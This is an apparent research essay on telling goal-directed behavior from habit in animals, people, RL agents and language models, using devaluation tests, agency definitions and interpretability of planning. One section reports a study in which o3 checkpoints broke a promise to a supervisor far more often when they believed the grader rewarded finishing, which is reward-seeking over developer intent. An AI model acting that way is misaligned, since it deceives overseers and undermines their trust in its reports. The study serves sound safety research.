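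Scattered mistakes are weak evidence of a second goal. Researchers can keep them in the denominator without lowering the identified objective's score, since completeness already allows for behavior that no rule can predict. Consistent mistakes need an explanation, and Hägele and colleagues associate them with consistently pursuing a wrong goal. But a mouse could also make them out of habit, or because it misreads the same corner every time.

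### The detours to a useless key

GPT-OSS-20B picked up the useless key in 17% of runs on the grid without a door. Its moves toward the key could reflect a second goal, a habit, or a false belief that the key was necessary. A false belief is plausible because the model had read in the prompt that keys open doors and that it had to fetch the key before it could open one. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress. That association may explain how the behavior arose in training, but it could have produced any of the three.

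| Why the model moved toward the key | Treatment of those moves | Moves explained by "reach the goal square" |
|---|---|---|
| It wanted to collect keys | Counted but unexplained | 97.2% |
| It wrongly believed it needed the key | Counted and explained | 99.3% |
| It acted from habit | Excluded | 99.3% |

The evidence of a systematic pattern is weak, even though 75% of the non-optimal moves went toward the key. Each of the 100 runs lasted at most 30 moves, and on average 2.8% of the moves in a run were mistakes, so there were at most 84 mistakes in total. On an open grid, about half of all possible moves bring the agent closer to any given square, so many mistakes would go toward the key even if the model ignored it. Arghal and colleagues don't report how often mistakes went toward the same square when it held no key.

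When two routes were equally short, the model tended to take the one with the key, which is better evidence. But it may have favored that route for other reasons, and the researchers don't report how often it took the same route in the matching grids without a key. The model reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key and 75.5% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

New experiments could distinguish the explanations. If the model acted on a false belief, it should leave the key alone once the prompt states that there is no door. If collecting keys was itself the goal, the model should still collect them, and find another way to the key when the usual route is blocked. If it acted out of habit, it should also still collect the key after the prompt changes, but fail when reaching it requires unfamiliar moves. Changing what an outcome is worth would also help distinguish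 a habit from a goal. Until someone runs such experiments, these results support at most a weak bias toward keys, learned in training.

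## Counting behavior that changes when its outcome changes

Psychologists who study animals have worked for decades on how to tell goal-directed actions from habits, which is the problem the useless key raises. They call an action goal-directed if it depends both on the animal's knowledge that the action produces a certain outcome and on how much the animal values that outcome now. A habit depends on neither. Researchers can test for each condition by changing whether the action produces the outcome, or how much the animal values it, after training and seeing whether the action changes too.

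### Making the outcome worthless

Adams and Dickinson developed the standard test, *outcome devaluation*, in the early 1980s with rats that pressed a lever for food pellets. It has three stages:

1. A hungry rat learns that pressing the lever produces a pellet.
2. Away from the lever, the rat eats pellets and gets an injection of lithium chloride, which makes it sick, so it comes to dislike them. A control rat gets the same pellets and injections on separate days and still likes the pellets.
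3. Both rats return to the lever, which no longer delivers anything.

*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (De Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) explains that the sickness can reduce pressing only if the rat knows that pressing produces pellets and takes their current value into account. The lever delivers no pellets during the test because a rat that pressed and got a disgusting pellet could learn from that experience to stop, even if it had been pressing out of habit.

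When they no longer wanted the food, rats with moderate training pressed less than control rats, but rats that had kept training long after learning the task went on pressing. Smith and Graybiel (2014) write in *Investigating habits* that researchers consider this persistence a defining mark of habit.

The test handles a case where MEG failed, the mouse that always runs to a lamp because the cheese has always been next to it. Researchers could feed the mouse cheese until it wanted no more, then turn on the lamp. If the mouse still ran to the lamp, they would exclude its runs as habit.

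The change can also be partial. Suppose a rat presses a lever ten times a minute for a pellet it likes and four times a minute after the pellet is devalued. Devaluation removed 60% of the presses, so researchers could give each original press a weight of 0.6 in the denominator of coverage. This assumes that the rat had completely stopped wanting the pellets and that the total number of presses is the sum of those due to habit and those due to goal pursuit.

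### Reversing the link between action and outcome

*Contingency degradation* leaves the outcome as attractive as before but weakens or reverses its link to the action. Researchers measure the link as

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, trained people to press keys for coins. During training, a press earned coins with probability 0.6 and doing nothing earned none, so pressing raised the probability of coins by 0.6 (ΔP = 0.6). In the test, a press still earned coins with probability 0.6, but doing nothing earned them with probability 0.9, so pressing lowered the probability by 0.3 (ΔP = −0.3). With one chance per second, someone who pressed throughout a two-minute test would collect coins about 72 times, and someone who never pressed would collect them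 about 108 times.

The link needs to become negative, because if ΔP falls from 0.6 to only 0.3 and pressing costs nothing, anyone who wants coins should keep pressing. Molinero and colleagues make this point about an earlier study, in which patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder pressed more than healthy people mainly when the link was weak but still positive. That result doesn't show that the patients acted from habit.

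Both tests can work well in rodents. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) trained mice to press a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. After some initial training, one group spent two days on the final reward schedule and the other spent seven. The researchers devalued the drink by letting the mice have as much of it as they wanted just before the test. They reversed the contingency by delivering a drink every 20 seconds but restarting the clock whenever the mouse pressed. The two-day group pressed less in both tests. The seven-day group did not respond to devaluation, and it pressed more than the two-day group when pressing delayed the drink.

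Manusky and colleagues then inhibited the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region long associated with habits, in the mice with longer training, which restored their sensitivity to both tests. The inhibition probably would not have had this effect if the mice had merely failed to notice the changes, so the result supports the view that the tests detect a real difference in how the brain controls an action.

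Researchers can't assume that behavior is habitual because an animal has practiced it for a long time. In *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021), rats that were free to press a lever throughout a session formed habits after about 360 rewarded presses. Other rats could earn pellets only while a 30-second tone was playing, and they remained goal-directed after roughly 1,054. They earned a pellet during only about half of the tones. Rats that earned at least one pellet during every tone did form a habit. Bouton suggests that animals pay less attention to what they are doing once the reward is fully predictable.

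### The search for habits in people

If long training turns actions into habits, people who practice a response more should find it harder to stop. In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues reported this effect with people who pressed keys for snacks. De Wit and colleagues then failed to produce it in five attempts. In one, students pressed a pedal to prevent a mild shock to the left or right wrist. Some had six practice trials and others had 99. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that it would get no more shocks. The students with more practice were no more likely to keep pressing for the safe wrist. The other attempts used loud noise, a task with rewards, and two versions of the snack experiment.

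Molinero and colleagues hoped that contingency degradation would reveal an effect of extra practice that devaluation had failed to show. In three experiments with 50, 57 and 147 participants, people practiced over three days and saw one cue far more often than another. By the end of training in the largest experiment, they pressed in 91% of the available seconds for both cues. When pressing became counterproductive, this fell to 40% for the cue with more practice and 38% for the other. The researchers did not find in any of the experiments that extra practice made people less sensitive to the change.

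Some participants kept pressing, but they tended to believe that pressing still produced coins. They were pursuing the coins because of a false belief, so their presses belong in the denominator.

Weak devaluation causes a similar error. In two later versions of the snack experiment, most participants kept pressing for a snack they had just eaten their fill of, whether they had trained for one day or three. The researchers concluded that one day is enough to form a habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected instead that many participants still wanted the snack. They might have planned to eat it later, for example, since they didn't have to eat it at once.

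They replaced the snacks with pictures of gold and diamonds that earned money, then announced that one of the two would now cost money. Of 107 participants, 71 (66%) clearly adjusted their behavior, and most of the others adjusted somewhat. If anything, more training made people more flexible, since 77% of those who trained for three days clearly adjusted, compared with 56% of those who trained for one. People who adjusted less also tended to find the devalued outcome more appealing, in this experiment and in the two snack experiments.

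These correlations were modest, between 0.20 and 0.32, and the study had no comparison group that received snacks, so it can't show that all the earlier persistence was goal-directed. It does show that researchers should check whether the outcome lost its value for each participant. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues also found that the standard analysis classed some participants as insensitive although they never pressed for the devalued outcome. These participants had pressed so rarely beforehand that their pressing could hardly decrease.

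People seem to form habits but can override them when they have time to think. Molinero and colleagues describe an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues in which people practiced one set of responses and then had to use another. After longer practice, people made more errors from the old set when they had only 300 to 600 milliseconds to prepare, but not when they had longer. Someone who stops pressing in an unhurried test may therefore have been pressing out of habit before it. These tests can misclassify habit as goal pursuit, which wrongly adds behavior to the denominator, and goal pursuit as habit, which wrongly leaves behavior out.

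### Finding positive evidence of a habit

Both tests identify a habit by a lack of change in behavior, but the animal may also fail to change because, for example, it is confused or never learned what its action produces. Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, propose also requiring that each cue trigger its own response.

The researchers trained 20 rats with two levers that delivered the same sugar pellet. One combination of light and sound meant that the left lever would work, and another meant that the right one would, with the sides swapped for some rats. The researchers then made half the rats averse to the pellets. In a test without pellets, these rats pressed as much as the others and mostly chose the lever that matched the cue. When pellets were available again, they pressed less than the others, which confirms that the aversion was real.

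Choosing the correct lever rules out general confusion, but a rat pursuing pellets would choose it too. The evidence for habit therefore still depends partly on finding no difference between two groups of ten rats. A second experiment strengthens this evidence by showing that the test can detect goal-directed control when it is present. After Turner and Balleine stopped rewarding presses during half the appearances of one cue, devaluation reduced the response to that cue but not to the other.

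That result also comes closest, of any in this research, to what coverage requires. In a single session, the same rats made some presses that belong in the denominator and some that don't, and the researchers could tell them apart by the cue.

### Whether habits depend on goals

Psychologists disagree about whether any behavior is a habit in this strict sense. *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* argues that a familiar context activates a habitual response directly, whatever the person wants at the time. It cites evidence from animal learning, neuroscience and computational modeling, and direct tests that found no hidden goals behind habits. A new analysis of data on action slips, in which people do something unintended, also suggested that goals don't affect whether the response is activated. A habit can still serve a goal, as when a commuter takes the usual route to work.

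The opposing view is that habitual behavior depends on goals. One argument is that apparent habits may serve a goal the experimenters forgot to devalue. In one experiment, smokers who had just smoked as much as they wanted kept working for cigarettes. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues explain that these smokers knew the craving would return and wanted cigarettes for later. Participants in the snack experiments may also have pressed keys because they were bored or thought that earning more would count as doing well.

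Some findings don't fit either position neatly. Smith and Graybiel used light to switch brain activity on and off in animals and concluded that brain circuits monitor some habits as they happen, even though they look automatic. Bouton reports that rats' habitual behavior becomes goal-directed again when they are put in a different cage or receive an unexpected reward. So a habit seems to suppress goal-directed control without erasing it.

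Hidden goals probably explain many failed devaluation tests in people. They don't explain well why people make responses that no longer serve the task only when under time pressure, or why mice become sensitive to devaluation again when researchers inhibit one brain region. Before excluding a habit from the denominator, researchers should therefore try devaluing the other outcomes it might serve. If the habit persists after all of these devaluations, excluding it is reasonable.

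### What different learning programs do

Reinforcement learning, which trains programs by reward, offers simple models of goal-directed and habitual control. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, compare three kinds of learner:

- A *model-free* learner stores how much reward each choice has led to. It has no record of where the reward came from, and many researchers use it as a model of habit.
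- A *model-based* learner stores where each step leads and what each place pays, and works out the best choice when it needs one. It is the usual model of goal-directed control.
- A *successor-representation* learner stores what each place pays and which places it usually visits after each starting point, but not the individual steps in between.

The stored visits are numbers M(s, s′), the expected number of future visits to place s′ from place s, with later visits counting for less. If R(s′) is what place s′ pays, the value of starting at s is

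V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) · R(s′)

An experiment by Momennejad and colleagues shows how the three differ. People learned that A leads through C to E, which pays $10, and that B leads through D to F, which pays $1. They then relearned only the second half of each route, without seeing A or B again. For some, the payments changed, so E paid $1 and F paid $10. For others, the routes changed, so C led to F and D led to E. In both cases, B became the better start.

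If each further step reduces the weight of a visit by 10%, M(A, E) and M(B, F) are both 0.9. A successor-representation learner first values A at 0.9 × 10 = 9 and B at 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. When the payments change, it updates R, so A is now worth 0.9 and B is worth 9, and it switches to B. When the routes change, it would need to update M for A and B, but it never visits them, so it still values A at 9 and makes the wrong choice.

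| Learner | Choice after the payments change | Choice after the routes change |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free | A (wrong) | A (wrong) |
| Successor representation | B (right) | A (wrong) |
| Model-based | B (right) | B (right) |

People adapted to both changes but did better when the payments changed, which suggests that they combine planning with something like a successor representation.

Changing the rewards is a form of outcome devaluation, and changing the routes resembles contingency degradation. A successor-representation learner passes the devaluation test but fails when the routes change, so researchers who used only devaluation would mistake it for a planner. Carvalho and colleagues point out that the early animal experiments have this gap because they changed only the value of the outcome. The learner can fail even when only the rewards change. If a place it has learned to avoid starts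 to offer a large reward, it may overlook that place because its stored predictions of future visits hardly include it.

This learner's wrong choice after the routes change still belongs in the denominator, because the learner is pursuing the $10 with an outdated record of where A leads, much like an agent with a false belief. The model-free learner's choice doesn't belong there under this definition, because it would stay the same whatever E paid.

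All three learners can update what they store during the relearning phase, but a *frozen* network, whose weights no longer change, can respond only to its current input. The maze-solving network receives a picture of the maze as input, so researchers can move a wall and check whether it takes another route. But the picture doesn't show how much reward the cheese gives, so if researchers set the reward to zero, the mouse will run to the cheese exactly as before. A rat that had never been sick would also keep pressing, so outcome devaluation can't show whether such a network's behavior is goal-directed or habitual.

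### Systems that would adapt to different consequences

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) formalizes a similar idea by defining agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. In the paper's examples, a company that sets its prices to maximize profit would change them if its customers became more sensitive to price, but a rock that happens to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues object to the comparison of agents with devices because a test based only on what a system actually does may misclassify the rock as an agent.

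Their example is a mouse that chooses to go left or right on ice. It ends up on the chosen side with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore reaches the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. If the ice changes so that the mouse ends up on the chosen side with probability only 0.25, these probabilities swap. A mouse that wants cheese and knows about the change should now choose left. If it still chooses right, it isn't an agent under this definition.

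The answer depends on how the mouse learns of the change. Kenton and colleagues let it learn from repeated trials and examine its policy after it has finished learning. Devaluation tests withhold feedback to prevent this learning. Turner and Balleine's rats pressed out of habit in the test without pellets, but pressed less once they could taste the pellets again. A habit that fades with experience can therefore count as adaptation under Kenton and colleagues' definition.

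Adaptation through retraining also counts, but only if the system being measured includes the training process. A thermostat doesn't adapt when someone replaces the heater with a cooler, although its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change. A frozen policy generally isn't an agent either, but the policy together with its training process is. Kenton and colleagues think that researchers looking for goal-directed behavior often need to include the training process in the system they study, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from it.

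Whether the training process counts as part of the system can determine how much behavior goes into the denominator of coverage. If it is included, nearly everything that reward has shaped in the maze-solving network counts as goal-directed, including its trips to the corner, since training with the cheese in other places would have changed them. If it is excluded, the frozen network isn't an agent and none of its behavior counts. Neither result separates the network's goals from its habits, so researchers measuring coverage need a test in which the system can learn that an outcome has changed but can't retrain the response itself.

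Language models make such tests possible because they can change their behavior in response to new text while their weights stay fixed. Kenton and colleagues consider people agents partly because people adapt when told that their actions have new consequences. By the same reasoning, a language model that changes its plan when its input describes a rule change would count as an agent without retraining.

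### A devaluation test for language models

In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) describe how to run outcome devaluation on an agent built from a language model, but they have not run the experiment. The paper is about compulsive behavior in people, which could come from weak goal-directed control or overly strong habits.

The experiment would start with identical copies of one agent that earn rewards for their responses to cues. One copy trains briefly and the other at length. The researchers then devalue an outcome. In *silent* devaluation, they set its reward to zero in a separate phase without telling the agent. In *told* devaluation, they tell the agent that the outcome is now worthless. The agents then take the test without feedback.

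Silent devaluation is closer to the rat experiments, because the agent has to learn separately which response produces the outcome and that the outcome is no longer rewarded, then connect the two. If experimenters change the reward through further training, the agent shouldn't be able to make the old response during that training, or the training could weaken the response directly. Told devaluation is easier to run and resembles the announcement about gold and diamonds. But the agent may also infer from the message what the experimenters expect, and could stop merely to comply.

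Imitation can also make a model's behavior look habitual. The text that language models learn from includes psychology reports that long training creates habits that survive devaluation. A model might keep responding after long training because it imitates this pattern, without having formed a habit. Schulz and Scheuber show that this concern is realistic by re-examining a study in which GPT-4 gave more anxious answers to a questionnaire after reading about traumatic events and calmer ones after a relaxation text. Three models from other developers, asked what a person would score, predicted the size of both changes. The experiment therefore can't distinguish an anxious state from a continuation of familiar text.

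One proposed check uses a *told copy*, which is the same agent without the training but with a description of the training history in its prompt. If the told copy also keeps responding for the worthless outcome, the result doesn't show that training created a habit. If it stops, training had an effect that the description did not, provided the copy has shown on another task that it can use such a description.

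Behavior in such a simple task has many possible explanations, so the researchers' design adds two measurements. They would ask the agent which outcome each response earns, and they would silence the internal pathway that links cues to responses.

| Explanation | When the agent ignores devaluation | Knowledge of outcomes | After silencing the pathway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak goal-directed control | After brief and long training | Poor | Still ignores devaluation |
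| Excessive habit | Only after long training | Intact | Responds to devaluation again |

Silencing the habit pathway is the most informative step because the agent's input stays the same, so any change in behavior must come from inside the agent. Manusky and colleagues did something comparable in mice, and the result matched the bottom row. To do this in a language model, researchers would have to find a habit pathway separate from the rest of the network, and there may not be one.

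### Changing what a model believes its grader wants

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a related test that uses language models' beliefs about their *grader*, the automated process that scores a model's outputs in training. The test examines whether models pursue the grader's approval or what their developers intend. The two goals lead to the same behavior as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so the researchers put them in conflict.

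Researchers trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, stating that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. They trained another copy on documents that reversed the two preferences. Both copies then faced a task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

The models were saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one reinforcement learning run, without safety training.

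| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A model that broke promises out of habit would do so equally often in both conditions, and one that followed OpenAI's leadership would show the opposite pattern. The later version's behavior therefore depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. On 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to side with the grader also grew over the run on average, while comparisons that didn't involve the grader changed little, so later versions probably had not just become more responsive to documents in general.

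Højmark and colleagues trained the beliefs into the models instead of stating them in the prompt because the models would probably not have believed such odd claims just from reading them. The models might also have recognized a test and done what they thought the evaluator wanted. The researchers left descriptions of how AI models behave out of the training documents, since a model could have imitated that behavior. To check the method, they applied it to three versions of another model, one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trying to please.

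The documents still seem to have changed more than the intended belief. In the earlier version of o3, both sets of documents lowered promise-breaking well below its original rate, perhaps because they made honesty more prominent. The results also apply only to the kinds of tasks the researchers tested.

The experiment is closer to contingency degradation without feedback than to devaluation, because it changed which behavior earns approval but not what approval is worth. It doesn't show whether a model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. Researchers could help distinguish these with a devaluation test, in which they convince the model that the grader's scores no longer have any effect. This would remove the model's reason to seek approval only if it wanted approval as a means.

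## Whether behavior alone can separate a goal from a heuristic

Tests that change an outcome, an action's effects or a model's beliefs each include only a few changes. A system could pass all of them because it has a stored response for each change.

Suppose a mouse can reach the cheese by a left route of 4 steps or a right route of 8. One mouse plans by comparing the routes and goes left. Another follows a lookup table that lists a move for every square, and the table also sends it left. The mice make the same moves and get the same behavioral score, like the two tic-tac-toe programs under the normal rules. Now researchers wall off the left route one step short of the cheese. The planner goes right, while the other mouse goes left and pushes against the wall. But if someone adds a page to the table for the walled maze, the two mice behave identically again. Each further wall can make their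 behavior differ until someone adds a page for that maze too.

The table would soon become impossibly large. A 10 by 10 grid has 180 places for an inner wall and therefore about 10^54 possible layouts. If researchers test the mouse on 100 random layouts, a table that covers half of all layouts has less than one chance in 10^30 of covering all 100. Success in many random mazes therefore practically rules out a plain table, but a short rule could still explain it. Keeping to the right-hand wall works in every maze without loops, though the mouse's detours into dead ends would reveal the rule. A program that blocks off every dead end and follows the remaining path takes the shortest route through every such maze, and it is unclear whether that program is a heuristic or a plan.

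In a comment on *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, Shimi argued that if a maze solver using heuristics and one using search behaved alike in every situation, the internal difference would be irrelevant. That is reasonable, but researchers have only a finite record of a system's behavior, and they usually want to predict what it will do in a maze they haven't tested.

### Choosing environments that reveal a goal

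Researchers can choose where to place walls to separate two explanations of an agent's behavior. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) worked out how much such changes can reveal. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring an agent's rewards from its behavior. In one of their examples, an agent always takes the shortest path to square x. It may value only x, or it may also value square y a little and pass through it when that adds no steps. Adding new walls shows that the agent does value y, and even prefers it when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4.

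If researchers can make any action lead to any square, they can determine the value an agent places on each of, for example, 100 squares in about 21 experiments, to within 1% of the range between best and worst. They first offer the agent choices between pairs of squares, which halves the candidates for the best square each time, and find the worst square the same way. They then offer every other square against a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjust the odds until the agent is indifferent.

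Researchers learn an agent's reward function more slowly when they can change its environment only by building walls. Amin and Singh simulated agents in 10 by 10 mazes where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. They assumed that the researcher sees what the agent would do from every square. With a single maze, the largest error in the inferred values was above 5 even for the best choice of maze. After 25 mazes chosen to rule out as many reward functions as possible, the largest error was 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two random selection methods.

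These results show how to tell one goal from another, but they assume that the agent has a goal and pursues it perfectly. Any behavior is optimal for an agent that values all squares equally, so no experiment can rule out that the agent being observed is indifferent in this way. Amin and Singh exclude this case by definition.

Their method can also mistake a habit for a goal. Suppose the cheese gives a reward of 1 for each step the mouse spends there, and rewards lose 20% of their value with each step of delay, as in the simulations. The mouse that pushed against the wall would then look like a perfect planner if the square before the wall gave a reward of 0.5 per step. When the left route is closed, that square is 3 steps away and worth 0.5 × 0.8³ ≈ 0.26, while the cheese is 8 steps away and worth 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17. When the route is open, the cheese is 4 steps away and worth 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41, so the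 mouse passes through the square and continues to the cheese.

Testing the mouse in more mazes could rule out this invented preference for the dead end. If the tests also ruled out every other reward function, researchers would know that the mouse is not a perfect planner. But once they allow for imperfect planning, many combinations of a goal and a way of planning fit the same behavior, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed.

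### What behavior predicts about a new environment

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, find limits on predicting even perfect planners from their behavior. They assume that an AI has a causal model of its world, correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the environment where researchers observe it, and always picks the action with the highest expected utility. They then ask whether observers can rule out even one action the AI might take in a new environment.

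In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also affects. The example's equations imply that treatment A works for 40% of patients and treatment B for 60%. At least two causal models fit all the observations. The AI then has to treat patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a set level. Under one model, A now works for 20% of these patients and B for 80%, while under the other, A works for 80% and B for 40%. Observers can't tell which model the AI has learned, so they can't predict which treatment it will choose.

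Observers can rule out more actions if the new condition was common in the original environment, or if they have watched the AI in several environments where it knew the effects of its actions. If the AI knows that part of its world has changed but not how, they can't rule out any action. They also need to know the AI's objective. When Bellot and colleagues assume only that the AI usually counts a recovery as a success, the range of possible preferences widens. If observers know nothing about how the AI's objective relates to recovery, any preference between the treatments is possible. Researchers looking for unknown goals are in roughly that position.

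These limits are worst cases, because they allow every causal model that fits the data, however contrived. A mouse that can see the new wall also has much less to guess about than the medical AI does. Still, a wrong move in a new environment is only weak evidence of a heuristic, since a perfect planner with a mistaken model could make the same move.

### Treating a system as if it had goals

Knowing how a system would behave in every possible situation wouldn't show whether it has a goal or follows a heuristic if researchers may attribute any goals and beliefs to it. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, study when people can treat a system *as if* it were an agent. They attribute to the system a goal and an environment it supposedly believes it is in, and they allow this attribution if the system's behavior gives it the best possible chance of achieving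 that goal in that environment.

Every system provably has at least one permissible attribution, though it may be trivial. If the system's behavior isn't random, some attribution makes exactly that behavior the only optimal one. One such attribution has the system believe that any deviation would make success impossible. On this reading, the mouse pushes against the wall because it believes that if it turned back, it would never get the cheese.

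McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" because it means that an agent's behavior need not distinguish it from other systems. In their companion paper, they point out that Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents with devices works only because it starts with well-defined classes of each.

Rajcic and Søgaard reach a similar conclusion through philosophy. On Dennett's view, several interpretations of a system can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. Part of a goal may also lie outside the system. They imagine a mouse that has learned to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. If a rival is present, it is also unclear whether a mouse that moves away from the cheese is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell.

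A useful denominator is still possible. McGregor and colleagues concede that their framework can't determine which attributions are better or more natural, and they doubt that the trivial ones would ever help explain a real agent. A graded definition can supply that comparison by measuring how much better a goal predicts behavior than chance or a list of rules does, and how complicated the goal has to be. Rajcic and Søgaard are themselves open to treating such measures as practical tools if researchers state the assumptions behind them and use them only in suitable settings.

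The definition of goal-directed behavior can also depend on what the measurement is for. Someone who wants to know whether a robot will find a way around locked doors could count a move as goal-directed if the robot would change it as needed across a stated range of door layouts. A large enough lookup table would then count as goal-directed within that range, which is acceptable because it would get around the doors just as well. The resulting coverage figure would apply only to that range, but this seems better than waiting for a definition that separates agents from everything else.

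### Plans inside Sokoban networks

When a system's behavior fits both a goal and a heuristic, examining its internals may show which one it uses. The best internal evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box back, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned a box-pushing game through model-free reinforcement learning, which gives it no built-in model of the game. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to predict from the network's activity the direction from which the player would next step onto each square and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Together, these predictions form a map of planned routes. The map became more accurate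 when the researchers made the network wait five steps before moving.

They then tested whether the plan controls behavior. They built 200 puzzles in which the player could take a short or a long route, and 200 more in which a box could be pushed along a short or a long route. They added the probes' patterns to the network's activity to mark the short route as unused and point the player or box toward the start of the long one. The network had to find the rest of the long route itself. Depending on the layer they edited, the player solved the puzzle by the long route in 90 to 99% of cases, compared with 28 to 34% when they added random patterns. For boxes, the figures were 56 to 81% and 4 to 32%.

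Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, analyzed the internals of a network of the same design. They found that 59 of its 96 channels store planned paths. The network extends these paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When a path runs into an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases it, which lets another path replace it.

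To check the labels, they erased what selected channels had stored from earlier steps and measured how many fewer puzzles the network solved.

| Channels erased | Drop in solve rate |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |
| The other 37 channels | 10.5% |

This is strong evidence of planning, and no score based on the network's moves could have provided it. But it doesn't divide the network neatly into goals and heuristics. The channels outside the plan hold some heuristics for choosing moves, and Taufeeque and colleagues could not find a clear role for 21 of these channels. The network's preference for short routes is also hard to classify. The network lost 0.1 points per step in training, but the path channels don't represent that penalty. It prefers short routes because they finish connecting first, and the researchers used this to make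 it take the longer of two paths. Judged by behavior alone, the network seems to have a goal of saving steps, but this preference is a side effect of how the plan forms.

### Heuristics and plans inside language models

Accurate behavior can also come from a collection of heuristics. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined how language models solve problems such as 226 − 68. The researchers looked in Llama3-8B for the *circuit*, the small set of components that performs the arithmetic. When they replaced the activity of all other components with its average, the circuit kept 96% of the model's performance.

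Most of the important neurons in the circuit respond to simple patterns. One becomes active when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and makes those numbers slightly more likely as the output. Together, many such neurons produce the answer 158. The researchers matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to simple patterns, counting any overlap above 60% as a match. They conclude that the model uses a "bag of heuristics" instead of a general method for arithmetic. This shows that correct answers are poor evidence of a systematic method. It doesn't show that language models lack goals, because doing arithmetic is not pursuing a goal.

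Two models can also produce similar text in different ways. Earlier research found that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes. When it is asked to follow a line ending in "grab it", it represents the word "rabbit" before it starts the next line, and suppressing that representation changes the ending. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the same task to the much smaller Gemma-2-2B, which produced a line ending in "habit". They found no sign that it had planned the word in advance. The components that favored "habit" affected the output only at the last word.

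One test for planning requires that the model internally represent a later token, and that suppressing that representation change the next token, change at least one token in between, and remove the later token from the output. In programming tasks, Gemma-2-2B sometimes planned one token and improvised the next. While writing a command to sort pairs by their second element, it added a comma because it was preparing to write the "1" that refers to that element. Suppressing "1" made the model close the bracket instead, and the program failed.

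Unlike most behavioral measures, this test can label single tokens, which is necessary for computing a denominator. But the researchers label a case "can't say" if the later token already appears in the prompt or if suppression produces nonsense, and they exclude these cases from their figures. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) also finds that how far ahead models plan depends on the task, so planning in one task may reveal little about planning in another.

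*Where's the Plan?* (2026) separates information that a probe can detect in a model from information that causally affects the output, because a model may contain a plan that it doesn't use. The Sokoban plans do causally affect the output, but the evidence is weaker for the maps decoded from GPT-OSS-20B. Even a plan that the model uses shows only that the model prepares for a later step, not what it is ultimately pursuing.

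### Using one method for both parts of the fraction

If researchers use internal evidence both to find the objectives and to decide which behavior is goal-directed, they can end up counting only the behavior those objectives explain as goal-directed. Behavior driven by an objective the method can't detect is then missing from both the numerator and the denominator of coverage, so failing to find that objective doesn't lower coverage.

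Suppose a mouse makes 1,000 moves, 600 to reach cheese, 300 to reach water and 100 out of habit. Researchers identify the cheese goal and count a move as goal-directed if their probe finds a plan behind it, but the probe detects only plans to reach cheese. They conclude that the cheese goal explains 600 of 600 goal-directed moves, or 100%, when it actually explains 600 of 900, or 67%. Repeating the analysis on more data would give 100% again, because the probe would still miss the plans to reach water.

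The choice of data can have the same effect. Nikankin and colleagues used only problems that the model solved correctly, both to find their circuit and to test it. They state this, and it is sensible for a study of how the model gets answers right. But the 96% is a share of performance on those problems, so a separate mechanism that produces wrong answers could not have lowered it.

Behavioral methods can also miss goals. If researchers consider only goals about where a mouse ends up, they can't identify a goal of staying out of the light, and they may dismiss the moves that serve it as habit.

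The obvious remedy is to identify objectives by looking inside the network and to determine the denominator with a behavioral test that changes walls and outcomes. The test doesn't have to detect every goal-directed move, but it needs to be about equally sensitive to objectives that researchers have found and those they have missed. If it detects 80% of the moves toward cheese and 80% of the moves toward water, the denominator is 480 + 240 = 720 moves. The cheese objective explains 480 of them, which gives the correct 67%. If the test detects only 40% of the water moves, coverage rises to 480 ÷ 600, or 80%.

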